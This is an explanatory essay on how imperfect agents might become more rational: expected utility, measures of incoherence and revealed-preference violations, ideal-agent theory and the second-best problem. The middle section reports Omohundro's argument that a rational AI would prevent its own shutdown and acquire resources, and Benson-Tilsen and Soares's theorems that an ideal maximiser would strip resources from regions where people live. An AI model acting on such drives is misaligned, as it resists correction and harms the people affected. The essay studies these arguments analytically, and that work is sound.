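# How Irrational Agents Might Become More Rational, and What the Study of Ideal Agents Shows About It

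## What it means for an agent to be more or less rational

Decision theory is the study of how agents should choose, and most of it concerns agents without faults. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it wants and believes, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. An ideal agent has no limit on computation and always takes the action with the highest expected utility, a term explained below. No actual agent is like that. People may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They hold opinions about likelihoods that cannot all be right, and they sometimes choose badly even by their own standards. The theory of ideal agents does not directly answer how a faulty agent might come to behave more rationally, or whether a precise account of the ideal agent helps anyone find out. Economists, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out parts of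 an answer, but they have not agreed on a general theory of how agents become more rational.

An agent is choosing between three flats. Flat A has the lowest rent, then B, then C. B is the largest, then C, then A. C has the shortest commute, then A, then B. The agent compares flats two at a time and prefers whichever is better on two of the three counts. It therefore prefers A to B (rent and commute), B to C (rent and size) and C to A (size and commute). Each comparison looks sensible, but together they form a circle, so whichever flat the agent holds, it would rather have another one. If it will pay a little for each swap, a trader can lead it back to the flat it started with, leaving it poorer. Theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. Whether such losses would make the agent change is a separate question.

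Several changes might count as making this agent more rational. It might drop one of its three preferences, or stop comparing flats in pairs and give each one a score. It might also keep its circular preferences but refuse to trade, which would protect its money. To say which of these changes is an improvement, and how large, we need a standard of rationality and a way to measure how far the agent is from it.

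### Preferences, credences and expected utility

An agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when offered both. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability.

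Suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. It assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to any walk with the umbrella and 0 to a soaking. Its credence in rain is 0.3. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so an agent that maximises expected utility carries the umbrella.

The numbers in that example came from nowhere, and one might reasonably ask why an agent should have any such numbers at all. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1947. They began with preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and set out four axioms:

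- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and C otherwise, to a gamble that gives B with the same probability, and C otherwise. The part that the two gambles share makes no difference.

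The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. No utility function fits the flat-hunter, whose preferences violate transitivity, because A's utility would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's.

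The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent that satisfies its axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility, even if the agent calculates nothing. The theorem places no limit on what an agent may want, so an agent that consistently prefers having a toothache can satisfy the axioms. It also takes the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped that assumption and used a longer list of axioms to derive both an agent's credences and its utilities.

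The theorem's main limitation here is that an agent either meets its conditions or fails. An agent that breaks transitivity once in a thousand choices fails, as does one that breaks it every time, and the theorem provides no way to rank the two. It also doesn't identify which preference a failing agent should give up.

### Three different faults

An agent can be irrational in its preferences, in its beliefs, or in how it uses both to choose an action. Fixing one of these problems does nothing to fix the others, though writers often treat irrationality as a single condition.

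The flat-hunter's trouble is in its preferences. It has the rents, the sizes and the commutes right, so more information would not help it.

Beliefs can be incoherent, or they can be coherent but wrong. An agent with credence 0.3 in rain and 0.9 in no rain is incoherent because the two numbers add up to 1.2, and the axioms of probability require them to add up to 1. An agent with credence 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain is coherent, but if it is standing under a black sky, it is badly wrong. Konek observes in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that conspiracy theorists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at prediction) may all have coherent credences, but the superforecasters' credences are much better guides to action. A false belief is not always the agent's fault, because good evidence sometimes misleads agents who follow it rationally.

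The remaining fault is bad choice. Suppose the agent with credence 0.3 in rain and the utilities given above leaves the umbrella at home. Its preferences and beliefs are in order, but it has failed to take the action they favour, perhaps out of habit or because it lacks the time and computation to work out the best action.

These faults can offset one another, so correcting only one of them may make an agent more rational in one respect but worse off overall. Suppose an agent's credence in rain is 0.1 although its evidence supports 0.3, and it carries an umbrella every day from habit. Given the evidence, the expected value of carrying the umbrella is 8. If the agent loses the habit but keeps the belief, it calculates that going without the umbrella is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and leaves it at home. That choice is correct given its belief, but its expected value given the evidence is only 0.7 ×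 10 = 7. Anyone stating the convergent rationality thesis, the claim that agents tend to become more rational as they become more capable, therefore needs to specify which fault is supposed to shrink.

### Measuring incoherence in beliefs

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in some claim and also 0.6 in its negation. A ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true is worth 0.60 to this agent, and so is a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is false. The agent buys both for 1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whether or not the claim is true.

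A set of bets with this property is called a Dutch book, and the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti defined incoherence as openness to one. According to *Dutch Book Arguments* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some versions of the argument assume that the agent will accept such bets, while others assume only that its credences make the bets acceptable. The weaker assumption is enough for measuring incoherence, because the loss of 0.20 reflects a clash between the two credences that exists even if nobody sells the agent tickets.

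The raw loss is a poor measure of irrationality because it depends on the size of the bets. With tickets that pay 100, the same agent loses 20, though its beliefs have not changed. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) deals with this by dividing the sure loss by the size of the bets, then choosing the stakes that make this rate as high as possible.

In the example, let the stakes on the two tickets be *a* and *b*. If the claim is true, the agent gains 0.4*a* and loses 0.6*b*. If it is false, the agent gains 0.4*b* and loses 0.6*a*. The agent loses overall in both cases only if each stake is less than one and a half times the other, and the rate of loss is highest when the stakes are equal. With stakes of 1 and 1, the sure loss is 0.2, which gives a rate of 0.1 when divided by the sum of the stakes and 0.2 when divided by the largest single stake.

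Schervish and colleagues consider six possible divisors. The size of a single bet can be its stake, the most the incoherent party could lose on it, or the most the other party could lose on it. For a set of bets, one can take either the sum of these sizes or the largest. Across the six divisors, our agent's two credences score from 0.1 to 0.5.

The choice of divisor also affects comparisons between agents. Suppose one agent would pay 1.01 for a guaranteed dollar and another would pay 50. If the divisor is the most the agent could lose, both score 1, because the loss and the divisor are the same amount. If the divisor is the stake, they score 0.01 and 49. The second result is closer to what most people would say, and Schervish and colleagues lean towards dividing by the stake on mathematical grounds, though they continue to consider all the options.

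The measure also applies to statistical testing. A statistician who tests every hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, however noisy the data, acts at one noise level as if the default hypothesis had a prior probability of about 0.76, and at another as if it had about 0.67. An opponent can exploit this gap with a set of trades that guarantees the statistician a loss. The guaranteed loss can be as much as about 0.083 of the sum of what the statistician could lose on each trade.

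A different approach uses accuracy instead of money. It scores each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and adds up the scores. The agent with credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation has an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether the proposition is true or false. An agent with 0.5 in each has an error of 0.50 in both cases. So the incoherent agent could have had a lower error without learning anything about the world.

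To see why, we can plot the two credences as a point on a plane. The coherent pairs, those that add up to 1, lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the truth is at one end of that line or the other. The agent's point, (0.6, 0.6), lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). Moving straight towards that point brings the agent closer to both ends. The squared distance between the two points is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is also how much the agent's squared error falls, from 0.52 to 0.50. When accuracy is measured by squared error, the squared distance to the nearest coherent credences always equals the largest gain in accuracy that the agent could have guaranteed itself.

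Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel based their measures of incoherence on this distance. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), they show that, for suitable pairs of measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make an agent more accurate, including moving straight toward the nearest coherent point. They add that being less incoherent and being more accurate are compatible but not equivalent aims. For example, an agent with credence 0.9 in a claim and 0.1 in its negation is fully coherent, but if the claim is false, its error is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, about three times that of the incoherent agent with 0.6 in each.

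Konek extends the point with an agent that knows a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. The agent correctly has credence 0.2 in heads, but it also has credence 0.2 in tails, which should be 0.8. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, cuts its error from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands, and leaves it no longer open to a Dutch book. But suppose it must then choose between option F, worth 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and option G, worth −1 on heads and 6 on tails. Given the true chances, the expected value of F is 3.8 and that of G is 4.6. An agent that acts on a credence of 0.2 in heads picks G, but after moving to 0.5 it picks F, the worse option.

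The old credence in tails was no help either, since an agent acting on it would already have picked F. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 spoils the good credence in heads without raising the credence in tails enough to help. The agent should instead keep its credence in heads and raise its credence in tails to 0.8, which makes it coherent and lowers its expected error to 0.32. The example supports Konek's conclusion that freedom from Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. He keeps the idea of approaching coherence by degrees, but wants a path chosen for its effect on choices as well as on accuracy, and argues that one exists when the two ways of scoring are similar enough.

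Learning does not reliably make an agent less incoherent on these scales. De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that conditionalization, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, is not defined for an agent that starts out incoherent. They extend one of the main arguments for the rule to find a property that such an agent's plans for updating should have. Babic (2021) argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that Bayesian updating can move an incoherent agent from relatively coherent credences to less coherent ones.

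Different measures can also rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents have credences about ten unrelated coin tosses. The first has credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails for one coin, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the other nine. The second has 0.59 and 0.59 for all ten. Dividing the sure loss by the sum of the stakes gives a rate of 0.1 for the first agent and 0.09 for the second, so the second is more coherent on this measure. Further Dutch books add to the stakes as well as to the loss, so only the worst one affects the rate. Dividing by the largest stake instead gives 0.2 and 1.8, and the squared distance to coherence is 0.02 for the first agent and 0.162 for the second. On both of these measures, the second agent is worse by a factor of eight or nine. Anyone who thinks that ten small inconsistencies are worse than one slightly larger one will prefer these two measures, but a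 person interested only in the most exploitable part of an agent's beliefs has some reason to prefer the first.

### Measuring inconsistency in choices

Credences and preferences are hard to observe. Purchases are easier, and economists have developed measures that need only prices and quantities.

Suppose an agent buys bundles of two goods. At prices (1, 2), it spends 10 on the bundle (2, 4), which is two units of the first good and four of the second. At prices (2, 1), it spends 10 on (4, 2). Each time, the other bundle would have cost 8. The first purchase suggests that the agent prefers (2, 4), since it could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 left over. The second suggests the reverse. No fixed utility function under which more is better can account for both purchases. They violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which forbids any loop of purchases in which the agent could each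 time have afforded the next bundle and at least once could have bought it for less than it spent.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed measuring such a violation by shrinking the budgets. His method treats the agent as if it had only a fraction *e* of what it spent on each occasion, and counts a purchase as evidence of preference only over bundles that the smaller sum would have bought. At *e* = 0.9, each budget is 9 and the other bundle still costs less, at 8, so the contradiction remains. At *e* = 0.8, each budget is 8 and neither alternative costs less than the budget, so the contradiction disappears. Afriat's efficiency index is the dividing point, here 0.8. A perfectly consistent agent scores 1. One can read the index as a tolerance for waste. In this case, the purchases make sense if the agent may have wasted up to a fifth of its money.

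*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) instead measures how much money a trader could extract from the agent. The trader buys the bundle (2, 4) at prices (2, 1) for 8 and sells it to the agent at prices (1, 2) for 10. The trader then buys (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) for 8 and sells it to the agent at prices (2, 1) for 10. The profit is 4 and the agent's total spending is 20, so the money pump index is 20 per cent. For a longer loop, the index is the sum of what the agent overspent at each step, divided by its total spending. The trader is hypothetical, and Echenique, Lee and Shum take no position on whether real traders drive inconsistent consumers out of markets.

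Grading rationality greatly changes how we read actual data. In two years of grocery records for 494 American households, Echenique and colleagues found that 396 violated the axiom at least once, so about four in five fail a yes-or-no test. But the index centred on about 6 per cent of food spending, roughly $12.80 a month, and they could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices accounted for it. They acknowledge that their test tends to reject too seldom, so this result is weaker support for the households' rationality than it may seem.

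The index is also difficult to compute in practice. With 26 observations per household, there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible loops to check. In a comment published under the same title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove that finding the index's mean or median over a household's violations is computationally hard.

In the example of the two bundles, both measures found a fifth of the money wasted. They agree there because the violation is symmetrical. Afriat's index depends only on the weakest link of a loop, the one that the smallest cut in the budget will break, whereas the money pump index adds up all the links. Echenique and colleagues constructed a consumer for whom this matters a great deal. With one choice of their free parameter, the consumer makes three purchases:

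1. It buys bundle X for 10 cents when bundle Y would have cost exactly 10 cents.
2. It buys Y for 10 cents when bundle Z would have cost exactly 10 cents.
3. It buys Z for a dollar when X would have cost 1 cent.

Any cut to the budgets, however small, makes Y unaffordable at the first purchase and Z unaffordable at the second. This breaks every loop, so Afriat's index is 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent consumer. Yet a trader who took this consumer round the loop would extract 99 cents out of $1.20. With more extreme values of the parameter, the share the trader could extract approaches 100 per cent.

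*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, which surveys the literature and proposes its own measure, lists several others, including the size of the largest consistent subset of an agent's choices and the number of violations. Of four of these measures, two rate one of the two consumers as more rational, and two rate the other as more rational.

| Measure | Consumer with two purchases | Consumer with three purchases | More rational |
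|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency index | 0.8 | 1 | the second |
| Largest consistent share of purchases | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | the second |
| Money pump index, longest loop | 20% | 82.5% | the first |
| Number of inconsistent loops | 1 | 3 | the first |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things: how small an error would account for the behaviour, how much of the behaviour can be kept as rational, how much money the agent could lose, and how often it goes wrong. An agent is more rational only relative to a measure, so the claim that some process makes agents more rational has no definite content without one. Choosing exploitability as the measure would still leave some ambiguity. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of a money pump, each of which characterises a different notion of maximising utility, so how much money a trader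 could extract depends on which kind of maximiser the agent falls short of being.

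## Why theorists analyse ideal agents first

Every measure of irrationality described so far has a perfectly rational agent at one end of its scale. Many theorists also start with such an agent, describing exactly how it would behave before asking how imperfect systems approach that behaviour or depart from it. According to Pasnau's *Epistemology Idealized* (2013), philosophers of knowledge have worked this way for centuries, first describing the ideal that people might hope to reach and then charting how people fall short of it.

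The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the method to machines that redesign themselves. In a talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that economists already had the theory needed to predict such machines, even though each version could differ from the one before. He thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's rational agent described people poorly but AI systems much better, because a self-improving system would remove its own irrationalities. That premise needs a separate argument, but given it, he can work out behaviour from the end state without following the path that leads there. He predicts that a rational agent will take the action that most increases its expected utility. For example, a program whose goal is to win chess games will win none after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. He derives three other tendencies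 the same way: using resources efficiently, acquiring more of them, and finding new ways to turn them into utility. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses the same theory to argue that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without careful design.

### What a perfect chess program is good for

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, gives a different reason for starting with ideal agents. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), he argues that people who could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power do not yet understand it. He does not claim that real systems will end up ideal.

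His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that supposedly played chess by machinery. Poe correctly concluded that it hid a human player, but he began from the false premise that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move necessarily follows from another.

In 1950, Claude Shannon described a method for playing perfect chess. A program lists every legal move, every reply to it, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from these results. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Every other position is a draw. The program picks a move that leads to the best result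 it can guarantee.

Shannon knew that no computer could finish this calculation for a real game. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) therefore also proposed a practical version, which stops the search early and uses an estimate of the position's value in place of the final result. Anyone who understands the perfect method knows what the practical version approximates. Soares counts forty-six years from that paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. *Unbounded analysis*, a reference entry on this way of working, adds that Deep Blue's code would have helped Poe less than Shannon's outline, because the code is far more complicated.

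Soares then describes a problem that nobody could solve even this way. A computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, has the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Its program could search through every possible model of its environment, but to count the diamond it would also need to find the carbon atoms inside each model. It would still need to find them after discovering that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write even a slow version of that program, so Soares concluded that some basic concept was missing.

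Readers of the post objected that assuming unlimited computing power may lead theorists to study the wrong problems. Kaj Sotala argued that the diamond puzzle comes from imagining an agent with a single true model of the world and enough computing power to run it at the level of particles. A limited agent would switch between several models, so it would instead face the puzzle of how to keep them matched to one another. Jacob Cannell compared the field to computer graphics, where engineers combine many special-purpose approximations and test them by experiment, without expecting to find an exact solution.

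Soares replied with an example from the history of AI. Programmers in the 1970s built systems out of large collections of ad hoc rules, and they could have said that the world was too messy for any other approach. Judea Pearl and others then worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge with probabilities, which replaced a whole class of those rules. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had taken over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally displaced the rules elsewhere. Developments since then support Cannell's view of how people build capable systems. But Soares was mainly concerned with whether people would understand the systems they built, which they may not even if the systems work.

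### The formula for rational action

Shannon's method depends on both players seeing the whole board. An agent in the world sees only part of it and has to learn the rest. Omohundro gives a formula for that case, which appears in slides from Self-Aware Systems' *Minds Making Minds* (2011) under the name "The Formula for Intelligence!" and again in Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*. The agent lives for N steps. At each step it receives a sensation S and then takes an action A. In slightly tidied notation, the rational action at step t is the action *a* that maximises

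```
Σ  U(S_1, …, S_N) × P(S_1, …, S_N | A_1, …, A_(t−1), a, R_(t+1), …, R_N)
```

The parts are as follows:

- U(S_1, …, S_N) is the utility of a complete sequence of sensations, from the first step to the last.
- P(… | …) is the agent's credence that this sequence will occur if it takes the actions listed after the bar.
- A_1, …, A_(t−1) are the actions it has already taken.
- R_(t+1), …, R_N are the rational actions at later steps. They depend on what the agent senses in the meantime, so it has to work backwards from the end, as in chess.
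- Σ means adding up over every way the remaining sensations could turn out.

This is expected utility applied to a whole life instead of a single choice. Suppose an agent has two levers to choose from and two pulls, and its utility is the number of payouts. It knows that lever 1 pays 60 per cent of the time. Lever 2 either always pays or never pays, and the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each. For a single pull, lever 1 is better, with 0.6 expected payouts against 0.5 for lever 2.

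With two pulls, the agent should start with lever 2. Half the time it pays, so the agent pulls it again and gets two payouts. Otherwise, the agent switches to lever 1 and expects 0.6. The expected total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. If the agent starts with lever 1, it learns nothing about lever 2, so its best second pull is lever 1 again, for an expected total of 1.2. The agent needs no separate instruction to explore, because exploring gives the higher expected total. This is why Omohundro can describe the formula as including learning, search and deliberation.

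This generality requires a lot of calculation. With S possible sensations and A possible actions, there are Sᴺ × Aᴺ possible histories of N steps, so a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ operations. The lever problem has two sensations (payout or none), two actions and N = 3, if it starts with a blank sensation. That gives 3 × 2³ × 2³ = 192 operations. The figure rises to about 10 million for N = 10 and about 6 × 10³¹ for N = 50. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would take about two million years to finish the N = 50 calculation.

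Omohundro accepts that in most environments an agent can only approximate the formula, and he gives a separate account of the best approximation for a given amount of computation. He also mentions subtleties in defining the formula for a system that can sense and modify its own structure. This complicates the question of how agents become more rational, because a change in how an agent chooses is a change to its structure.

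### When an ideal agent takes resources

A good example of the method is *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), in which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turn one of Omohundro's conclusions into theorems. They ask when an ideal agent will take resources from a place it does not care about.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent takes an action in each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions. Some actions require certain resources, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Regions affect one another only through this pool. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. It always picks a strategy that maximises this sum.

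Suppose such an agent cares only about the warmth of a house. With what it already owns, it can achieve a utility of at most 12. With firewood from a nearby forest, it could achieve 18. The agent is indifferent to the forest, meaning that every state of the forest has the same value for it. Felling trees requires an axe, but the agent still has the axe afterwards.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like the felling a "cheap lunch": it may need some resources to get going, but it never uses any up and at some point it yields new ones. Their central theorem is that every optimal strategy takes new resources from the forest if the following conditions hold:

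- The agent is indifferent to the forest.
- The felling uses only resources that the plan for the house leaves free. If the agent needs the axe in the house all day, this condition fails.
- The felling supplies the extra resources that the better plan for the house requires.
- The better plan beats the best result the agent could get without the forest, here 18 against 12.

Any strategy that takes nothing from the forest has a utility of at most 12, plus the forest's constant value. Felling the trees and heating the house gives 18 plus the same constant, so no strategy that leaves the forest alone can be optimal. If the wood were useless, a weaker theorem would apply. Some optimal strategy would still take the wood, because taking it would not reduce utility, but another might leave it.

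A little concern for the forest is not enough to save it. If the agent values the forest's best state at most 4 more than its worst, the theorem still applies, because 18 is more than 12 + 4. If the difference is 8, the theorem no longer applies, and what the agent does depends on the details.

The Bit Universe is a toy world in which one can watch this happen. It is divided into regions, each a row of places that hold a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, permanently turning a 0 or a 1 into an X and gaining a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

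Suppose an agent starts with no energy in a world of two regions, each with four places. Region A is 0000 and has weight 1. Region B is 1101 and has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. If the agent leaves B alone, it has to burn two of A's bits to turn the other two into 1s, for a utility of 2. It does better to burn all of B, which leaves B as XXXX and lets the agent turn A into 1111, for a utility of 4.

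If B instead has a weight of 0.5, burning a 1 in B loses the agent 0.5 but lets it gain a 1 in A, so it still burns everything. With a weight of 2, B's 1s are too valuable to burn, but the agent burns one of A's bits to turn B's remaining 0 into a 1, leaving B as 1111. Anyone living in B who liked it as 1101 is disappointed in all three cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise conclude that a powerful maximiser will probably interfere with the region where other people live, whether or not it cares about that region.

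"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses its model to answer several critics of Omohundro. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, however abundant resources are elsewhere, the agent spares a region only if taking the resources there would use up more than it gains. Other critics expected AI systems to trade with people instead. The agent in the model does trade, but only while trade gains it more than force would.

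The theorems are sound, and their authors describe them as mathematically easy. The results depend mostly on the assumptions. The agent is assumed to know the results of all its actions and to find the best strategy without effort. Its utility is assumed to depend only on the final state, so it can spend as long as it likes gathering resources without losing utility.

The largest gap, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, is that their model is not suited to finding the conditions under which a bounded agent would start to behave this way. A sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser would probably strip the forest if it could work out how, but the model does not determine when it could. The paper also leaves incentives to become more rational for later work on bounded agents. Its model could not have covered these incentives, since an agent that already finds the best strategy every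 time has nothing to gain by becoming more rational. The model therefore describes only how an agent behaves once it has become fully rational.

### Three uses of an ideal

Theorists use an ideal agent to predict where a process will end, to measure error, and to choose the next step. An ideal agent that is good for one of these jobs can be bad for another.

To predict that agents will become ideally rational, we need a process that takes them there, or close enough that they behave in much the same way. For Omohundro the main process is self-improvement, but he also points to designers. In Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, each interception uses two missiles costing $50,000 apiece, and many incoming rockets will land harmlessly in fields. The designers must weigh the probability and severity of harm against the cost of firing. If no utility function fits the system's choices, it will sometimes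 act inconsistently, and people may die. The designers therefore have strong reasons to make the system approximate a maximiser of expected utility, even if it never modifies itself. This account is plausible for a narrow system with a clear purpose and a careful designer, but it gives much less reason to expect the same of an agent that nobody designed for a particular task.

We can measure error against an ideal even if no agent ever reaches it or moves towards it. Shannon's complete game tree defines a blunder in chess as a move that turns a won position into a drawn or lost one, though nobody can write out the tree. Afriat's index similarly measures how far a consumer's choices fall short of perfect consistency. But the ideal defines only what counts as zero error, not how to compare larger errors, so the measures described earlier could rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

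Using the ideal as a guide to the next step assumes that an agent does better as it gets closer to the ideal. If that were true, a faulty agent could improve by correcting any fault it noticed.

### The second-best objection

Suppose a bet wins £100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses £100. An agent that cares only about money should take it, since its expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +£20. But suppose the agent overestimates the chance of winning as 0.7 and counts losses double, although by its own standards a pound lost matters no more than a pound won. It values the bet at 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = +10 and rightly accepts. If it corrects only its belief, it values the bet at 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 and wrongly refuses.

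Making the corrections in the other order would have worked for this bet, but it fails for others. If the agent had stopped counting losses double and kept its false belief, it would have valued this bet at +40 and accepted. When the true chance of winning is 0.45 and the agent believes it is 0.55, the agent with both faults values the bet at 55 − 90 = −35 and rightly refuses. Once it weighs losses correctly, it values the bet at 55 − 45 = +10 and wrongly accepts.

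Now suppose the agent faces many bets with the same stakes, and its true chances of winning are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It overestimates each chance by 0.1. The table shows its average loss per bet compared with an agent that has neither fault.

| Faults that remain | Accepts if the true chance is above | Average loss per bet |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Counts losses double | 0.67 | 2.78 |
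| Overestimates its chances | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0 |

Correcting only the agent's optimism or only its fear of losses makes it worse off than correcting neither, because the optimism had been making up for most of the fear.

In economics, a general result of this kind is the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. In *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, Daoust (2024) sets out the mathematics and asks how far it applies to beliefs. An agent maximises a quantity that depends on at least three continuous variables, subject to a constraint on the values they can take together. At the best point, certain ratios hold between the variables' marginal effects. A further constraint may make one of those ratios impossible. The theorem gives conditions under which the best remaining option then violates the other ratios too, even though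 the agent could still meet them.

In Daoust's example, welfare depends on amounts of apples, bananas and cherries, and each fruit is worth more in combination with the others. The ideal amounts are about 0.58, 0.67 and 0.67, which give a welfare of 1.218. He then adds a constraint that forces the ratio for apples and cherries to twice its ideal value. Keeping the amounts of bananas and cherries equal would preserve the ideal ratio for that pair, but it gives a welfare of only about 1.097, whereas 0.33 apples, 0.63 bananas and 0.95 cherries give 1.108. The difference is small, but it refutes the rule that one should keep whatever parts of the ideal one can.

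Daoust lists some signs that a problem of this sort is present. Two variables may work only in combination, like a car and petrol. One may substitute for another, as a second car does for the first. Or they may cancel each other out, like the pleasures of driving and drinking. In each case, nobody can find the best value of one variable without looking at the others. If the variables are independent, an agent can safely correct them one at a time.

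Daoust also warns that people mean several things by approximating an ideal. Suppose an ideal party has a hundred guests and cake for a hundred. If nobody comes, baking for a hundred anyway copies a feature of the ideal and wastes the cake. Keeping the ideal ratio of one slice per guest still makes sense, because it means baking nothing. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem matters because it shows that even keeping ideal ratios can be a mistake. Daoust points out that several philosophers who appeal to the theorem are describing the easier problem of copying features. The bet is another example of that easier problem. It has only two faults, so it is not an instance of the theorem, but the faults interact in the way that Daoust's signs describe, so the rule of correcting whatever fault one notices still fails.

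### Replies to the objection

Julia Staffel has given the fullest defence of the ideal as something to approach by degrees. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), she argues that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Her earlier work with De Bona showed that certain moves towards coherence always improve accuracy. According to Konek's summary of the book, she shows there that at least one such move also reduces the agent's exposure to Dutch books. She does not claim that every step towards coherence helps.

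The same holds for the bettor, although her theorem does not cover its kind of faults. Suppose it reduces both faults together, so that it overestimates its chances by 0.05 and counts losses one and a half times. It then values the original bet at 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 150 = +12.5 and still accepts. Over the whole range of bets, its average loss falls from 0.44 to 0.25, and it keeps falling if the agent continues to shrink both faults in proportion. The agent can therefore approach the ideal safely, but only if it knows about both faults and roughly how large each one is. An agent that has noticed only its optimism cannot tell that it should leave that optimism uncorrected for now.

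Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* has a chapter on agents that fall short of several norms at once, which distinguishes a "bundle" strategy from a "piecemeal" one, and an appendix on conflicting ideals. According to Daoust, she accepts that second-best problems can arise when the ideals have several sources that do not always agree. This concession matters here because the agents discussed can be wrong in their beliefs, preferences and choices all at once.

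An incoherent agent could copy the ideal agent's procedure instead of trying to move closer to its state, but Babic's result about Bayesian updating counts against this strategy. Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more or less coherent, depending on the data it happens to observe, so the agent's progress depends partly on luck.

Jennifer Carr's defence of ideal theory in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) does not rely on the claim that moving closer to the ideal is always an improvement, and she acknowledges that it may not be. On her account, theories of ideal and of limited agents rank possible states in the same way but differ in which circumstances they treat as fixed. In her example, a library user called Kerry ought to return her books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are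 true, but the second rules out the possibilities in which she arrives on time.

Carr writes about belief, but she thinks some of her points extend to practical choice, and her account fits the bettor well. If the bettor can change both faults, it ought to correct both. If it can't stop counting losses double, it ought to choose the best of the remaining options, which may mean keeping its optimism when choosing bets. The ideal supplies the ranking of options in both cases, but it doesn't follow that the agent should do whatever most resembles the ideal. Kerry, for example, gains nothing by rushing to reach the library at 6:40, after it has closed.

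This keeps the ideal as a standard but largely gives up on using it as a guide. Carr finds that trade-off worthwhile because she thinks judgements about limited agents depend on convention and context. Different people hold different limitations fixed, and she sees no privileged way to choose between them. She thinks only judgements about ideal rationality avoid this problem, so a theory of rationality needs them. Her argument is strongest against the complaint that ideals are pointless because nobody meets them. It is less useful for deciding which fault to correct first, because that depends on the circumstances that she says have no privileged description.

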